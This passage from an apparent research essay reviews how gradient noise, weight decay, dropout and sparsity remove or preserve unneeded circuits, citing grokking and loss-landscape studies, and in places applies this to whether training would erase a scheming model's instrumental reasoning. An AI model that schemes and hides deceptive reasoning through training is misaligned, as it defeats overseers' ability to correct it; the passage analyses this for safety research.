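Qiu and colleagues tested the general formula on transformers that predicted the pixels of small greyscale images. After measuring the gradient noise as rescaled by Adam, they used the formula to forecast how the loss would change under different learning-rate schedules. The theoretical constant is 0.25, and a single fitted value of 0.21 matched the loss curves closely across schedules, model sizes and training lengths.

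The total excess loss in a language model can be large. Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B models on 608 billion tokens, then lowered the learning rate steadily to zero over another 50 billion. In the run with the smallest batches, this second stage reduced the loss on C4, a standard collection of web text, by 0.057 nats. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a drop of only about 0.003 from the extra tokens alone. Smaller fluctuations in the weights probably explain most of the rest, though any change in the training data between the two stages could have contributed.

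That fall is about 2,000 times the difference in loss made by 0.1% of Chinchilla's parameters. But it is the sum over roughly a billion weights, an average of about 50 trillionths of a nat per weight. A harm that depends on a few directions can be much larger than the fluctuations in those directions even if it is tiny compared with the total. If the benefit of removing a circuit is spread over a million weights, the relevant noise is about 50 millionths of a nat.

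### The river valley

Lowering the learning rate reduces the excess loss proportionally, so training can resolve smaller differences in loss. It also slows the movement that the average gradient produces, so a run that used a very low learning rate from the start would fluctuate little but make little progress.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off by picturing the loss as a steep-sided valley with a river that slopes gently downwards. A simple example is the loss ½γx² − y, where x is the distance from the river and y is the distance travelled along it. Noise moves the weights from side to side in x, while the average gradient slowly increases y. A tenfold higher learning rate speeds up progress along the river tenfold, but it also increases the loss added by the fluctuations tenfold. The best plan is to keep the learning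 rate high for most of the run and lower it near the end, so that the fluctuations shrink and the progress along the river shows up in the loss.

Wen and colleagues proved a version of this result for SGD, in which the excess loss is proportional to the learning rate. Their constant is one half rather than the one quarter derived above. Their proof assumes a straight river and noise only across the valley, and they conjecture that a curved river behaves similarly.

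They also tested the picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it at a constant learning rate, then measured the loss along the straight line between the weights at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped between the two ends, as it would if the ends lay on opposite sides of a valley. When they instead lowered the learning rate over the last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from one end to the other.

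Later experiments found the same shape. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) repeated the test on a language model and a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, and obtained similar curves. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) plotted the loss over two directions at once. The plots showed a clear valley when the learning rate began to fall, a less pronounced one halfway through, and only a basin at the end. These experiments cover one or two directions out of many millions, so they support the picture but don't show that the whole loss surface has this shape. Some later work assumes the shape, such as the theory of momentum in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026).

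The predictability of the text may determine which directions are steep and which are flat. Wen and colleagues studied a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the lowest loss, the total curvature for a city is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. It is zero if everyone has the same name and one half if there are only two names and they are equally common. Uncertain predictions therefore produce the steep directions, and nearly certain ones produce the flat directions.

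The loss is nearly flat in the direction of a slightly harmful component. If the component raises the loss by d = 30 millionths of a nat, the curvature, 2d, is only 0.00006. In plain gradient descent, how far the component fades depends on the sum of the learning rates over the whole run. Lowering the learning rate at the end does little to remove it, because its gain is still drifting slowly towards zero. The lower rate helps with components whose gains have already come close to zero and are fluctuating there. A run that stops early, or lowers its learning rate too soon, leaves more of the slowly drifting components in place.

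### Noise that deletes neurons

Noise can also simplify a network. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that SGD cannot leave certain settings of the weights. If a neuron's input weights, output weights and bias (the constant added to its input) are all zero, and the neuron outputs zero when its input is zero, then every batch gives these parameters a gradient of zero. Two neurons in the same layer with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical.

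Near such a setting the noise is weak, because it shrinks along with the distance. Let θ be that distance for a single weight. Its movement then resembles geometric Brownian motion, a random process in which every change is proportional to the current value:

change in θ = μθ dt + ζθ dB

Here μ is the average growth rate, ζ is the strength of the noise, dt is a short interval of time and dB is a random change with average zero. If θ rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, it ends at 99% of its starting value, although the two changes average to zero. For the same reason, the logarithm of θ drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2 instead of μ. If this rate is negative, θ almost certainly shrinks towards zero, even when μ is positive.

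In a network, the average growth rate near zero is −L''(0), where L''(0) is the curvature of the loss there. If D(θ) measures the strength of the gradient noise, then ζ² is its curvature, D''(0). The weight is attracted to zero when

L''(0) + ½D''(0) > 0

If the neuron is harmful, L''(0) is positive and the condition always holds. If it is slightly helpful, the loss falls as θ moves away from zero, so L''(0) is negative, but noise can still outweigh the benefit. With L''(0) = −0.01 and D''(0) = 0.03, the sum in the condition is 0.005, and training removes a neuron that would have lowered the loss.

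Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ¼(θ² − m)², which is lowest at θ = √m and θ = −√m and has a local peak at zero. With weak noise, the simulated weights gathered around the two low points. When the noise was strong enough that ζ² exceeded 2m, they all collapsed to zero. A model of a single neuron trained on randomly perturbed targets collapsed just as suddenly when the noise, multiplied by the learning rate, outweighed the relation between inputs and targets that the neuron could have learned.

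Of two neurons with the same average benefit, gradient noise more readily deletes the one whose effect varies more between batches. The condition for deletion has no term for how much computation either neuron performs.

In the experiments on full networks, Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 for 100,000 steps and ResNet-18 for a million. After training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical input and output weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts. In VGG-16, the fraction of distinct neurons fell sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which they take as a sign that collapse counteracts excess capacity. Keeping the learning rate high after the training loss had levelled off reduced the number of distinct neurons further and improved accuracy on new images once the rate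 dropped.

In the theory, the noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, but changing the batch size had complicated effects. For networks with many weights, Chen and colleagues proved only that their condition is sufficient for collapse, not that it is necessary. Groups of identical neurons give the network fewer independent parameters, but every copy still runs, so the duplicated computation remains until someone merges the copies.

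Chen and colleagues did not test transformers, and there are two reasons to expect a weaker effect in large language models. Batches of millions of tokens make D''(0) small. Collapse also requires the noisy steps to shrink as the weight approaches zero, and AdamW's rescaling largely undoes this shrinking. A neuron at exactly zero would still stay there, but the derivation gives no reason to think AdamW's noise would pull other neurons to zero.

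## Weight decay and other explicit penalties on unused computation

Plain gradient descent leaves a computation alone if it has no effect on the loss, but weight decay shrinks its weights anyway. Language-model developers mostly apply decay through AdamW, whose full rule is

new weight = old weight − η × (m/√v + λ × old weight)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the decay coefficient, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, and v is a running average of the squared gradient. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for pretraining.

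Under plain SGD, weight decay is the same as adding an L2 penalty to the loss, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Chou (2025) explains in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* that this equivalence fails for Adam. Adam would divide the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient, while AdamW applies the decay separately.

### How fast an unused weight fades

If a weight's gradient is exactly zero, each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. The number of steps until half of it remains is

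half-life = ln 2/(ηλ)

For a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, this is about 23,000 steps.

The learning rate changes during a run, so the total fading depends on the sum of the learning rate over all steps. Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters trained for about 500,000 steps. Its learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, give the model's decay coefficient as 0.1. The average learning rate was about 55% of the peak, so the run lasted nearly twelve half-lives, most of them in the first half of training, when the learning rate was high.

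| When the weight stops receiving a gradient | Weight left at the end | Product of two such weights left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.03% | under 0.00001% |
| Halfway through | 14% | 1.9% |
| After three quarters | 58% | 34% |
| After nine tenths | 85% | 72% |

The last column applies to a component whose output is proportional to both an input weight and an output weight, so the output fades twice as fast as either weight. Decay would almost completely erase a circuit that was useless from the start, but would leave most of one that became useless near the end of training. Decay removes even less during fine-tuning at low learning rates. At a learning rate of one millionth, the half-life is about 7 million steps, far longer than a typical fine-tuning run.

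These figures require a gradient of exactly zero, as when no later layer reads the component's output. If the component has even a negligible effect, AdamW's rescaling turns its tiny, noisy gradient into updates of ordinary size. (The exception is a gradient smaller than the tiny constant that AdamW adds to √v to avoid dividing by zero.) Chou derives what happens when such updates are independent of the weight. Each step adds a random change while decay removes a fixed fraction, and the two balance when

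average squared weight = ηC/(2λ)

where C is the average squared update. With C = 1, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the typical weight is about 0.04. That is not small, since many language models start training with weights of about 0.02.

The weight's original value still decays with the same half-life, and random values gradually replace it. AdamW can therefore erase a useless computation without shrinking the weights that performed it.

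### The balance between gradient and decay

A useful weight stops shrinking when the gradient's push away from zero equals the pull of decay. Under plain SGD, this happens when

size of the average gradient = λ × size of the weight

Weight decay can remove most of a useful component. Suppose a component with gain g lowers the loss by 30 millionths of a nat at its best gain of 1, so that the remaining loss is d(1 − g)² with d = 0.00003. Under SGD with a weight decay of λ = 0.001, the gain settles at 2d/(2d + λ), or about 6% of its best value.

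In AdamW, weight decay is balanced against the gradient divided by its typical size, rather than the gradient itself. A weight therefore survives if its gradient is consistent, even when the gradient is very small. For example, if a weight's gradient averages 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is only 1% of the typical size. If another weight's gradient averages 0.00001 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, the average is about 10% of the typical size. With a decay of 0.1, the first weight can stay at a size of about 0.1 and the second at about 1, although the second's average gradient is 100 times smaller.

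When noise dominates, the component's gain under AdamW settles at

g = 2d/(2d + λs)

where s is the standard deviation of its gradient from batch to batch. The noise reduces the effective strength of the decay from λ to λs. In a batch of 4.2 million tokens, with a standard deviation of 1 from token to token, s is about 0.0005. The component then keeps about 55% of its best gain despite a decay of 0.1, and about 92% if the noise is ten times smaller. If it harmed the loss by the same amount instead, the gradient and decay would work together. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it would fade to 37% of its initial gain in about 45,000 steps, compared with 80,000 without decay.

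With weight decay, as without it, the gradient preserves a schemer's instrumental reasoning until the network has a more direct way to produce the same behaviour. Even then, weight decay favours the more direct way only if it uses smaller weights.

### Two copies under weight decay

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem about this kind of competition in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same output with a smaller parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

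In their model, several circuits give identical outputs on the training data, and the network adds these outputs together. Circuit i has strength wᵢ, and its parameter norm at strength 1 is Pᵢ. Multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, so at strength wᵢ its norm is wᵢ^(1/κ) × Pᵢ. For circuits without biases, κ is roughly the number of weight layers in the circuit. The L2 penalty is then proportional to

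sum over all circuits of wᵢ^(2/κ) × Pᵢ²

Because the circuits are interchangeable on the training data, the ordinary loss depends only on their total strength. The penalty alone determines how to divide that total. Varma and colleagues proved that when κ is at least 2, the lowest loss gives no strength to any circuit that is less efficient than the best one. When κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share proportional to

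Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

In one of their simulations, κ is 1.2 and the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the general one. By the formula, the memorising circuit still has one ninth of the total strength when the loss is lowest.

The earlier example of two copies that ended training at 0.7 and 0.3 illustrates the theorem. If the copies are equally efficient, the result under SGD depends only on κ. When each copy is a single weight, κ is 1 and the penalty is a² + b². At the learning rate and coefficient used above, decay halves the difference between the copies every 23,000 steps until they contribute equally. When each copy is a product of two weights, κ is 2 and every split between the copies has the same penalty, so the ratio of 7 to 3 never changes. When each copy is a product of three weights, the larger copy grows and the smaller one shrinks until only the larger one contributes.

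If copy b needs 10% more squared weight than copy a for the same output, the best split depends on κ. With κ = 1, the loss is lowest when a produces about 52% of the output and b about 48%. With κ = 2, it is lowest when a produces all of the output. The same is true with κ = 3, but gradient descent can end at a local minimum instead. If b starts with more than about 57% of the output, weight decay shifts all of it to b, the less efficient copy. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes only where the loss is lowest.

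Even when decay chooses the right copy, a small difference in efficiency makes it slow. For two-weight copies under SGD, the ratio of b to a halves in about

half-life of an unused weight/(2 × fraction of squared weight saved)

With a half-life of 23,000 steps, a 10% difference in squared weight takes roughly 127,000 steps to halve the ratio, and a 0.1% difference takes over 11 million. Over a training schedule like Llama 2's, a 0.1% difference would reduce the ratio by less than 2%. So if a schemer's route to good behaviour needed 0.1% more squared weight than a direct route, this kind of selection would hardly affect it in a single run.

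In this simple model, AdamW preserves both copies, whereas SGD would eventually remove the less efficient one. In a two-weight copy, the gradient on each weight and its noise are both proportional to the other weight. AdamW divides by the gradient's typical size, which cancels this factor, so all four weights receive the same average gradient update. Decay then brings them to the same size, and copy b keeps about 48% of the work. Real circuits may behave differently because their gradients differ in more than scale, but the theorem still can't be applied directly to a model trained with AdamW.

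A transformer circuit also has no clear value of κ. A neuron has input and output weights, which suggests 2, and an attention head multiplies more matrices together. But transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, which weakens the link between the size of the weights and the size of the output. Circuits can also share weights, whereas the theorem assumes each has its own. If scheming reused planning circuits that the model needed anyway, it would add little to the penalty.

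### Long computations with small weights

Weight decay penalises only the size of the weights, so a hundred weights of 0.1 have the same penalty as a single weight of 1.

Spreading a computation over more weights can even reduce the penalty. Suppose a network needs to add an available signal to its output at full strength. It can do this with a single weight of 1, whose square is 1. If a hundred neurons carry the same signal, a weight of 0.01 on each gives the same output, but the squared weights add up to only 0.01. Ignoring the weights needed to produce the signal in each neuron, weight decay therefore favours the version with a hundred times as many multiplications.

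It is harder to keep the weight penalty small for serial computations, because a signal that passes through many small weights weakens at each one. A transformer can partly avoid this by restoring the size of its activations between layers, so a long chain doesn't necessarily need large weights. The penalty for ten extra steps of instrumental reasoning could be large or small, depending on how the network carries them out.

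### Decay in attention layers

Kobayashi and colleagues studied a case in which weight decay completely removes weak computations. They proved that an L2 penalty on two matrices has the same local minima as a penalty on the singular values of their product. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along its separate directions, and the number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank. The result applies to attention heads, which multiply their query and key matrices together, and also their value and projection matrices.

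In a two-layer linear network with suitably scaled inputs, weight decay of strength λ reduces each singular value s of the best solution without decay to s − λ, or to zero if s is not greater than λ. With a decay of 0.4, a signal of strength 1 shrinks to 0.6, while a signal of strength 0.3 disappears. In a single matrix, the same penalty would only multiply each singular value by 1/(1 + λ), leaving the rank unchanged. The threshold λ applies to useful signals as well as waste, and it doesn't depend on how much computation either one takes.

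They then trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens using AdamW, and found that a weight decay of 0.1 noticeably reduced rank, measured as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. In the finished Llama 2 model, the paired attention matrices also matched closely in size, as the theory predicts under weight decay.

Han and colleagues repeated the rank measurement on newer designs and found a weaker effect. In OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters, a weight decay of 0.1 left the query-key and value-projection products close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product at nearly full rank. Weight decay at the default setting may therefore remove few directions from attention in current models.

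### When decay lowers the loss

If weight decay mainly removed wasted computation, it should lower the training loss or leave it unchanged. The results depend on how long the model trains and how often it sees the same text.

In Kobayashi and colleagues' runs, a decay of 0.1 throughout the network reduced perplexity on unseen text from 12.00 to 11.67, a drop in loss of about 0.028 nats. Most of the gain came from the MLP layers. When those layers already had a decay of 0.1, adding the same decay to attention lowered perplexity only from 11.72 to 11.67, which is not much more than the uncertainty. Lower rank in attention therefore contributed little to the improvement.

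Han and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the weight decay coefficient with the lowest loss on unseen text was between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, and values below 0.1 made little difference. At 140 tokens per parameter, a decay of 0.1 did better than the larger values they tried, with a loss of 2.609 nats compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Stronger decay in these longer runs must have removed or weakened something useful. However, the models with a decay of 0.3 or 1.0 performed better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, despite their higher pretraining loss.

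Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found that weight decay gave no benefit in a single pass over the data. Ordinary next-token models with a billion parameters, trained on 96 billion different tokens, learned faster without it. When the models were instead trained on a billion tokens repeated 96 times, removing decay severely worsened the loss on unseen text. Repetition lets a model memorise its examples, and decay helps limit this. Large models see most of their text only a few times, so this benefit should be smaller for them.

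Other single-pass results are more favourable to weight decay. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared two versions of Muon, an alternative to AdamW that adjusts whole weight matrices at once. The version that applied decay to all parameters performed much better in models with 124, 210 and 720 million parameters. The two versions also set their learning rates differently, which may explain some of the gap.

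A lower loss is also weak evidence that decay removed waste, because decay also affects training in other ways. Shrinking the weights makes each update larger relative to them, which changes how fast the whole network learns. Ni and colleagues add that without decay the weights keep growing, which risks rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. None of these studies separated such effects from the removal of useless circuits.

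### Neurons that become duplicates

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, followed individual neurons in a 200-neuron network trained with weight decay. The network learned to fit four points on a curve that two neurons could produce. They trained it for 80,000 steps using plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.001, so the half-life of an unused weight was about 6,900 steps.

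The network fitted the points within a few hundred steps, when its neurons still responded to the input in many different ways. Their outputs shrank until about step 16,000, and the active neurons then gradually aligned into a few groups. Neurons within each group computed the same thing up to a scaling factor, which Xu and colleagues call condensation. An otherwise similar network without weight decay fitted the points just as quickly but never condensed.

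Neurons that were inactive on every training point had a gradient of exactly zero, and their outputs faded at twice the rate of a single weight, as calculated above. But weight decay did not reduce the active neurons to one per group. The network kept running the duplicates even though it came to compute a simpler function that a much smaller network could have computed. This fits the theorem of Varma and colleagues, since a neuron's output depends on a product of two weights and the penalty is the same for one neuron as for several identical ones that together produce the same output.

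Condensation took more than eleven half-lives in this network, about as many as the Llama 2 schedule provides, so training time alone would not rule it out in a large model. However, the network was trained on only four noise-free points, and every gradient step used all of them. A language model's gradients remain noisy, and its text contains far more to learn. Xu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on a synthetic task, where a weight decay of 0.8, eight times the usual coefficient, aligned rows of the query and key matrices into groups. Their theory does not cover transformers.

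### Dropout

Dropout, the random switching-off of components during training, can reward redundancy. Suppose that training drops each of the two single-weight copies independently with probability p and divides the surviving outputs by 1 − p. If x² averages 1, the average loss becomes

½(a + b − 1)² + ½ × p/(1 − p) × (a² + b²)

The second term has the same form as an L2 penalty on the copies' outputs. It is smallest when a and b are equal, and it falls further if more copies contribute. With p = 0.1, the minimum loss is 0.050 with one copy and 0.026 with two. Dropout therefore favors backups that the network would not otherwise need. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropout also caused neurons to condense into groups.

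Dropout can also penalise the length of a computation. If good performance depends on ten steps in sequence, and each step uses one component with a 10% chance of being switched off, all ten components stay on only 35% of the time. A direct route with one step would work 90% of the time. This penalises the serial reasoning in Carlsmith's calculation far more strongly than the estimated loss from displaced capacity does. But training can reduce the penalty by adding computation instead of removing it. If each step has two independent components and needs only one of them, the ten-step chain also works about 90% of the time.

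Many developers now leave dropout out of pretraining, where a model sees most text only once, so neither effect would arise there.

### Limiting the number of weights

An L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, removes weak connections more completely than weight decay does. Weight decay pulls a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, while the pull of an L1 penalty stays constant, so the weight reaches exactly zero if the gradient of the training loss is too small to offset it.

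Developers can also limit the number of nonzero weights directly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then removed as many components as possible while preserving performance on simple Python tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss.

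The ordinary models therefore used many more connections for each task than the task required, and standard training had not removed them. But at a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights performed worse, and a sparse model had to be larger overall to make up the loss. Using many connections may be an efficient way for an ordinary model to fit many computations into limited space, even if each computation alone could use fewer. A limit on connections also does not limit the number of serial steps, so a long chain with few connections per step could still satisfy it.

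## Controlled experiments on small arithmetic tasks

Grokking, the delayed switch from memorised answers to a general rule, lets researchers watch training remove a circuit that has become unnecessary. Once a network is nearly 100% accurate on new examples, it no longer needs the memorised answers.

### Memorised sums and a general circuit

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. Sums wrap round to zero at 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or 30%. Every step used all the training pairs, so the gradient had no batch noise. The optimiser was AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. At these settings an unused weight halves in about 690 steps, compared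 with 23,000 at typical language-model settings.

The general circuit treats numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, and the network stores its sine and cosine. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. For each possible answer c, the network then outputs a weighted sum, over several frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

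Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The main network used five of the 56 possible frequencies, and deleting any of the five from its output raised the loss considerably.

Memorised answers have no such regularity, so their contribution spreads across all the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used this difference to measure the two circuits separately. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting the five frequencies from the output, which shows how well the memorised answers work alone. The restricted loss is the loss after deleting almost everything except those five frequencies, which shows how well the general circuit works alone. They used these measures to divide training into three phases.

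| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

By step 9,400 the general circuit was in place, but the memorised answers still interfered with the output on new pairs. Removing them took another 4,600 steps, or 6.6 half-lives of an unused weight. Replacing memorisation with the general circuit took about 18 half-lives in total, starting at step 1,400. With four other random seeds, the memorisation phase again ended at around step 1,400, but the later phases varied in timing.

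Weight decay drove the replacement. The sum of the squared weights fell while the general circuit formed, and fell faster during cleanup. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not generalise, and in a typical run the excluded loss never rose. Weaker decay slowed the replacement. Dropout worked in place of weight decay, but an L1 penalty did not.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proved why the loss contributes so little at this stage. When the weights are close to a set of zero-loss solutions, gradient descent on the loss moves them almost straight back towards that set. The loss therefore only keeps the weights near the set, while weight decay moves them along it towards smaller values. The proof assumes squared error, very small steps and very weak decay. In small networks that learned modular addition, the actual updates came closest to the predicted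 direction during grokking.

Musat's simplest example resembles the two copies a and b. A network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ learns addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from weights of −1 and 1, gradient descent reaches roughly 0 and 2 within about ten steps. These weights fit the example but give wrong answers for most other sums. Over a few hundred more steps, weight decay brings both weights close to 1, the value that gives the right answer for every sum. The final solution has a smaller sum of squared weights than the earlier one, but it uses two weights instead of one.

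Weight decay can also remove memorised answers that lower the training loss. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, gave random labels to 35% of the training examples in a modular addition task. A network can fit these labels only by memorising them. Without regularisation, their network memorised them and still learned the rule. Some of its neurons had the periodic weights that the rule requires, while others had irregular weights. Deleting the irregular neurons reduced accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples but not on new ones. With enough weight decay, nearly all the irregular neurons became periodic, and the network gave the true answers to the wrongly labelled examples, even though this raised the training loss.

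Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor, also stopped the network from reproducing the wrong labels. But it only reduced the memorising neurons' output without removing them, much as the theory of a harmful disturbance predicts.

### Changing which circuit is cheaper

If weight decay favours whichever circuit needs smaller weights, changing the training data should be able to reverse the outcome. Varma and colleagues, whose theorem describes how decay divides work between interchangeable circuits, reasoned that memorisation needs larger weights with every additional example, while the general circuit can stay the same. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the general circuit does.

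The first experiments tested the premise. Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, and they needed larger weights to produce a given strength of output as the number of examples grew. In networks that had learned the rule, the size of the weights needed did not depend on the number of examples.

Varma and colleagues then took networks that had learned addition modulo 113 from all the pairs and continued training them on a small subset. The networks already answered every example in the subset correctly, so nothing in the data contradicted the rule they had learned. Yet when the subset was small enough, they went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the other pairs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which the paper calls ungrokking. The general circuit was compact and worked on every pair, but training still replaced it once memorising the subset needed smaller weights.

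Varma and colleagues found the same threshold for ungrokking at every strength of weight decay they tried. Their theory predicts this, because stronger decay speeds up the transition without changing which circuit needs less weight. Nanda and colleagues got an apparently conflicting result when they trained networks on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 53, which is only about 840 examples. The networks generalised with a decay of 5 but never with a decay of 1. Nanda and colleagues suspected that memorising so few examples needed so little weight that only strong decay could favour the rule. If Varma and colleagues are right, the networks with weaker decay may just have needed more time.

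Selection becomes slow and unreliable when the two circuits need similar weights. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six networks finished with middling accuracy on new pairs (83% in one example). Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking and attribute it to a mixture of the two circuits. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps, or improved in several stages, before they generalised fully. The researchers guess that many of the unfinished networks would also have reached full accuracy with longer training. Decay was similarly slow to separate the two-weight copies when their squared weights were close.

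### The weight norm and the delay

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) recorded the weight norm of small networks when accuracy on pairs of numbers not used in training reached 90%. For addition modulo 59 with a weight decay of 1, this norm was about 55 whether the networks trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. It was about 49 with a decay of 3 and 63 with a decay of 0.3. At a decay of 3, raising the learning rate tenfold changed the time to generalise by a factor of seven but barely changed the norm.

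A network might have to reach the critical norm before it can generalise, or the norm might merely happen to fall at the same time. To find out, Truong and colleagues rescaled all the weights at every step after memorisation to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its critical value. Every condition used the same initial weights and training pairs.

| Norm, as a multiple of the critical value | Median steps to generalise |
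|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at all four norms, so no particular value is necessary. (A few at the highest norm had not done so when training stopped at 30,000 steps, so the last figure is slightly too low.) But the delay grew steeply with the norm. Up to about 1.25 times the critical value, the results fit

steps to generalise ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

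where ρ is the multiple in the table. Raising the norm by a tenth of its critical value roughly doubles the delay. The hold has to last, since a single rescaling changed the delay by no more than about 15%.

Circuits still compete when the norm is fixed, because rescaling shrinks all of them whenever one grows. A larger norm may weaken this competition by leaving room for both the memorised answers and the general circuit. That would explain the delay, but Truong and colleagues did not manipulate the circuits themselves, and they describe the norm and the general circuit as linked only in timing.

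The law also depends on the architecture. A one-layer attention network without normalisation followed the same pattern, but with an exponent about twice as large. When the network included LayerNorm, which rescales its activations, holding one group of weights at a high norm at most doubled the delay. Nearly all language models use similar normalisation, so the steep dependence on the norm may not apply to them.

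Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm. They trained a network on arithmetic modulo 113 until it had learned the rule, then used it to teach a second network arithmetic modulo 107. The second network learned partly from the correct answers and partly by matching the teacher's output probabilities. It generalised without weight decay while its weight norm kept rising, even when it trained on only 20% of the pairs, which is too few for a network trained from scratch to generalise.

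However, the teacher's probabilities contain information about the rule that the bare answers lack. When networks were trained without a teacher on 30% of the pairs, one with weight decay generalised, and one without it had not after 15,000 steps. The student's success shows that a network can learn the general circuit without decay. It is weaker evidence that the memorised answers disappear, because accuracy would also rise if they remained but a stronger general circuit outweighed them. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments produced grokking without decay or a teacher, although more slowly. They suggest some implicit bias of gradient descent adds to the effect of decay.

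### What survives cleanup

Nanda and colleagues' main network kept some computation that it did not need. Its embedding contained a sixth frequency that later layers hardly used, and its output had small components outside the five key frequencies. Deleting all those components lowered the loss on new pairs by 70%, from 0.24 to 0.07 millionths of a nat. The network therefore still contained slightly harmful computation after 40,000 steps, many of them at almost zero training loss. The harm was less than a hundredth of the 28 millionths of a nat that the corrected Chinchilla formula gives for a thousandth of the parameters. It was also measured on new pairs, so the extra computation may have been harmless or even useful on the training pairs.

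The main network used five frequencies, but fewer would have been enough. Four networks that differed from it only in their random seed used three or four, and all had slightly lower losses on new pairs.

The additional frequencies do have some use, because a single frequency scores the correct answer only slightly above some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 0.9985, compared with 1 for the correct answer. A network that used only this frequency would have to multiply the scores by about 10,000 to be as confident as the trained networks were. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer a score of −0.990, so a network that uses both frequencies can separate the two answers with a much smaller multiplier. Weight decay therefore favours several frequencies over one, although a single frequency would take less computation.

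Weight decay may have added computation elsewhere in the same network. Two of the network's four attention heads did little except amplify the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay kept the embeddings small and that the network used the two heads to compensate. If so, larger embeddings could have made both heads unnecessary. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay used even more frequencies, as expected, because dropout favours redundant computation. Those that dropped a fifth of their neurons at each step used eight or nine frequencies, though they were slightly less accurate.

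In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found similar redundancy in networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another gives a result that is also among the 120. The networks represented each rearrangement by a matrix and multiplied the matrices. Several sets of matrices multiply in the same way that the rearrangements combine, and one set is enough if it gives every rearrangement a different matrix. Across 50 random seeds, the networks most often used two sets, and some used more.

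One common set, the sign representation, records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, so it cannot identify the answer by itself. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, it appeared around step 250. A set that could identify the answer by itself appeared around step 50,000, but the sign circuit remained. It occupied 7 of the 128 neurons, and two others were always off. Deleting the sign circuit's contribution to the output raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 0.0006, so the finished network still relied on it, just as the network with two copies relied on b, although a single adequate set could have identified the answer.

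The networks did not reliably learn the most efficient set either. The two smallest sets that suffice are the same size, and one performs better for a given weight norm, but training produced the other more often despite weight decay.

### Differences from language models

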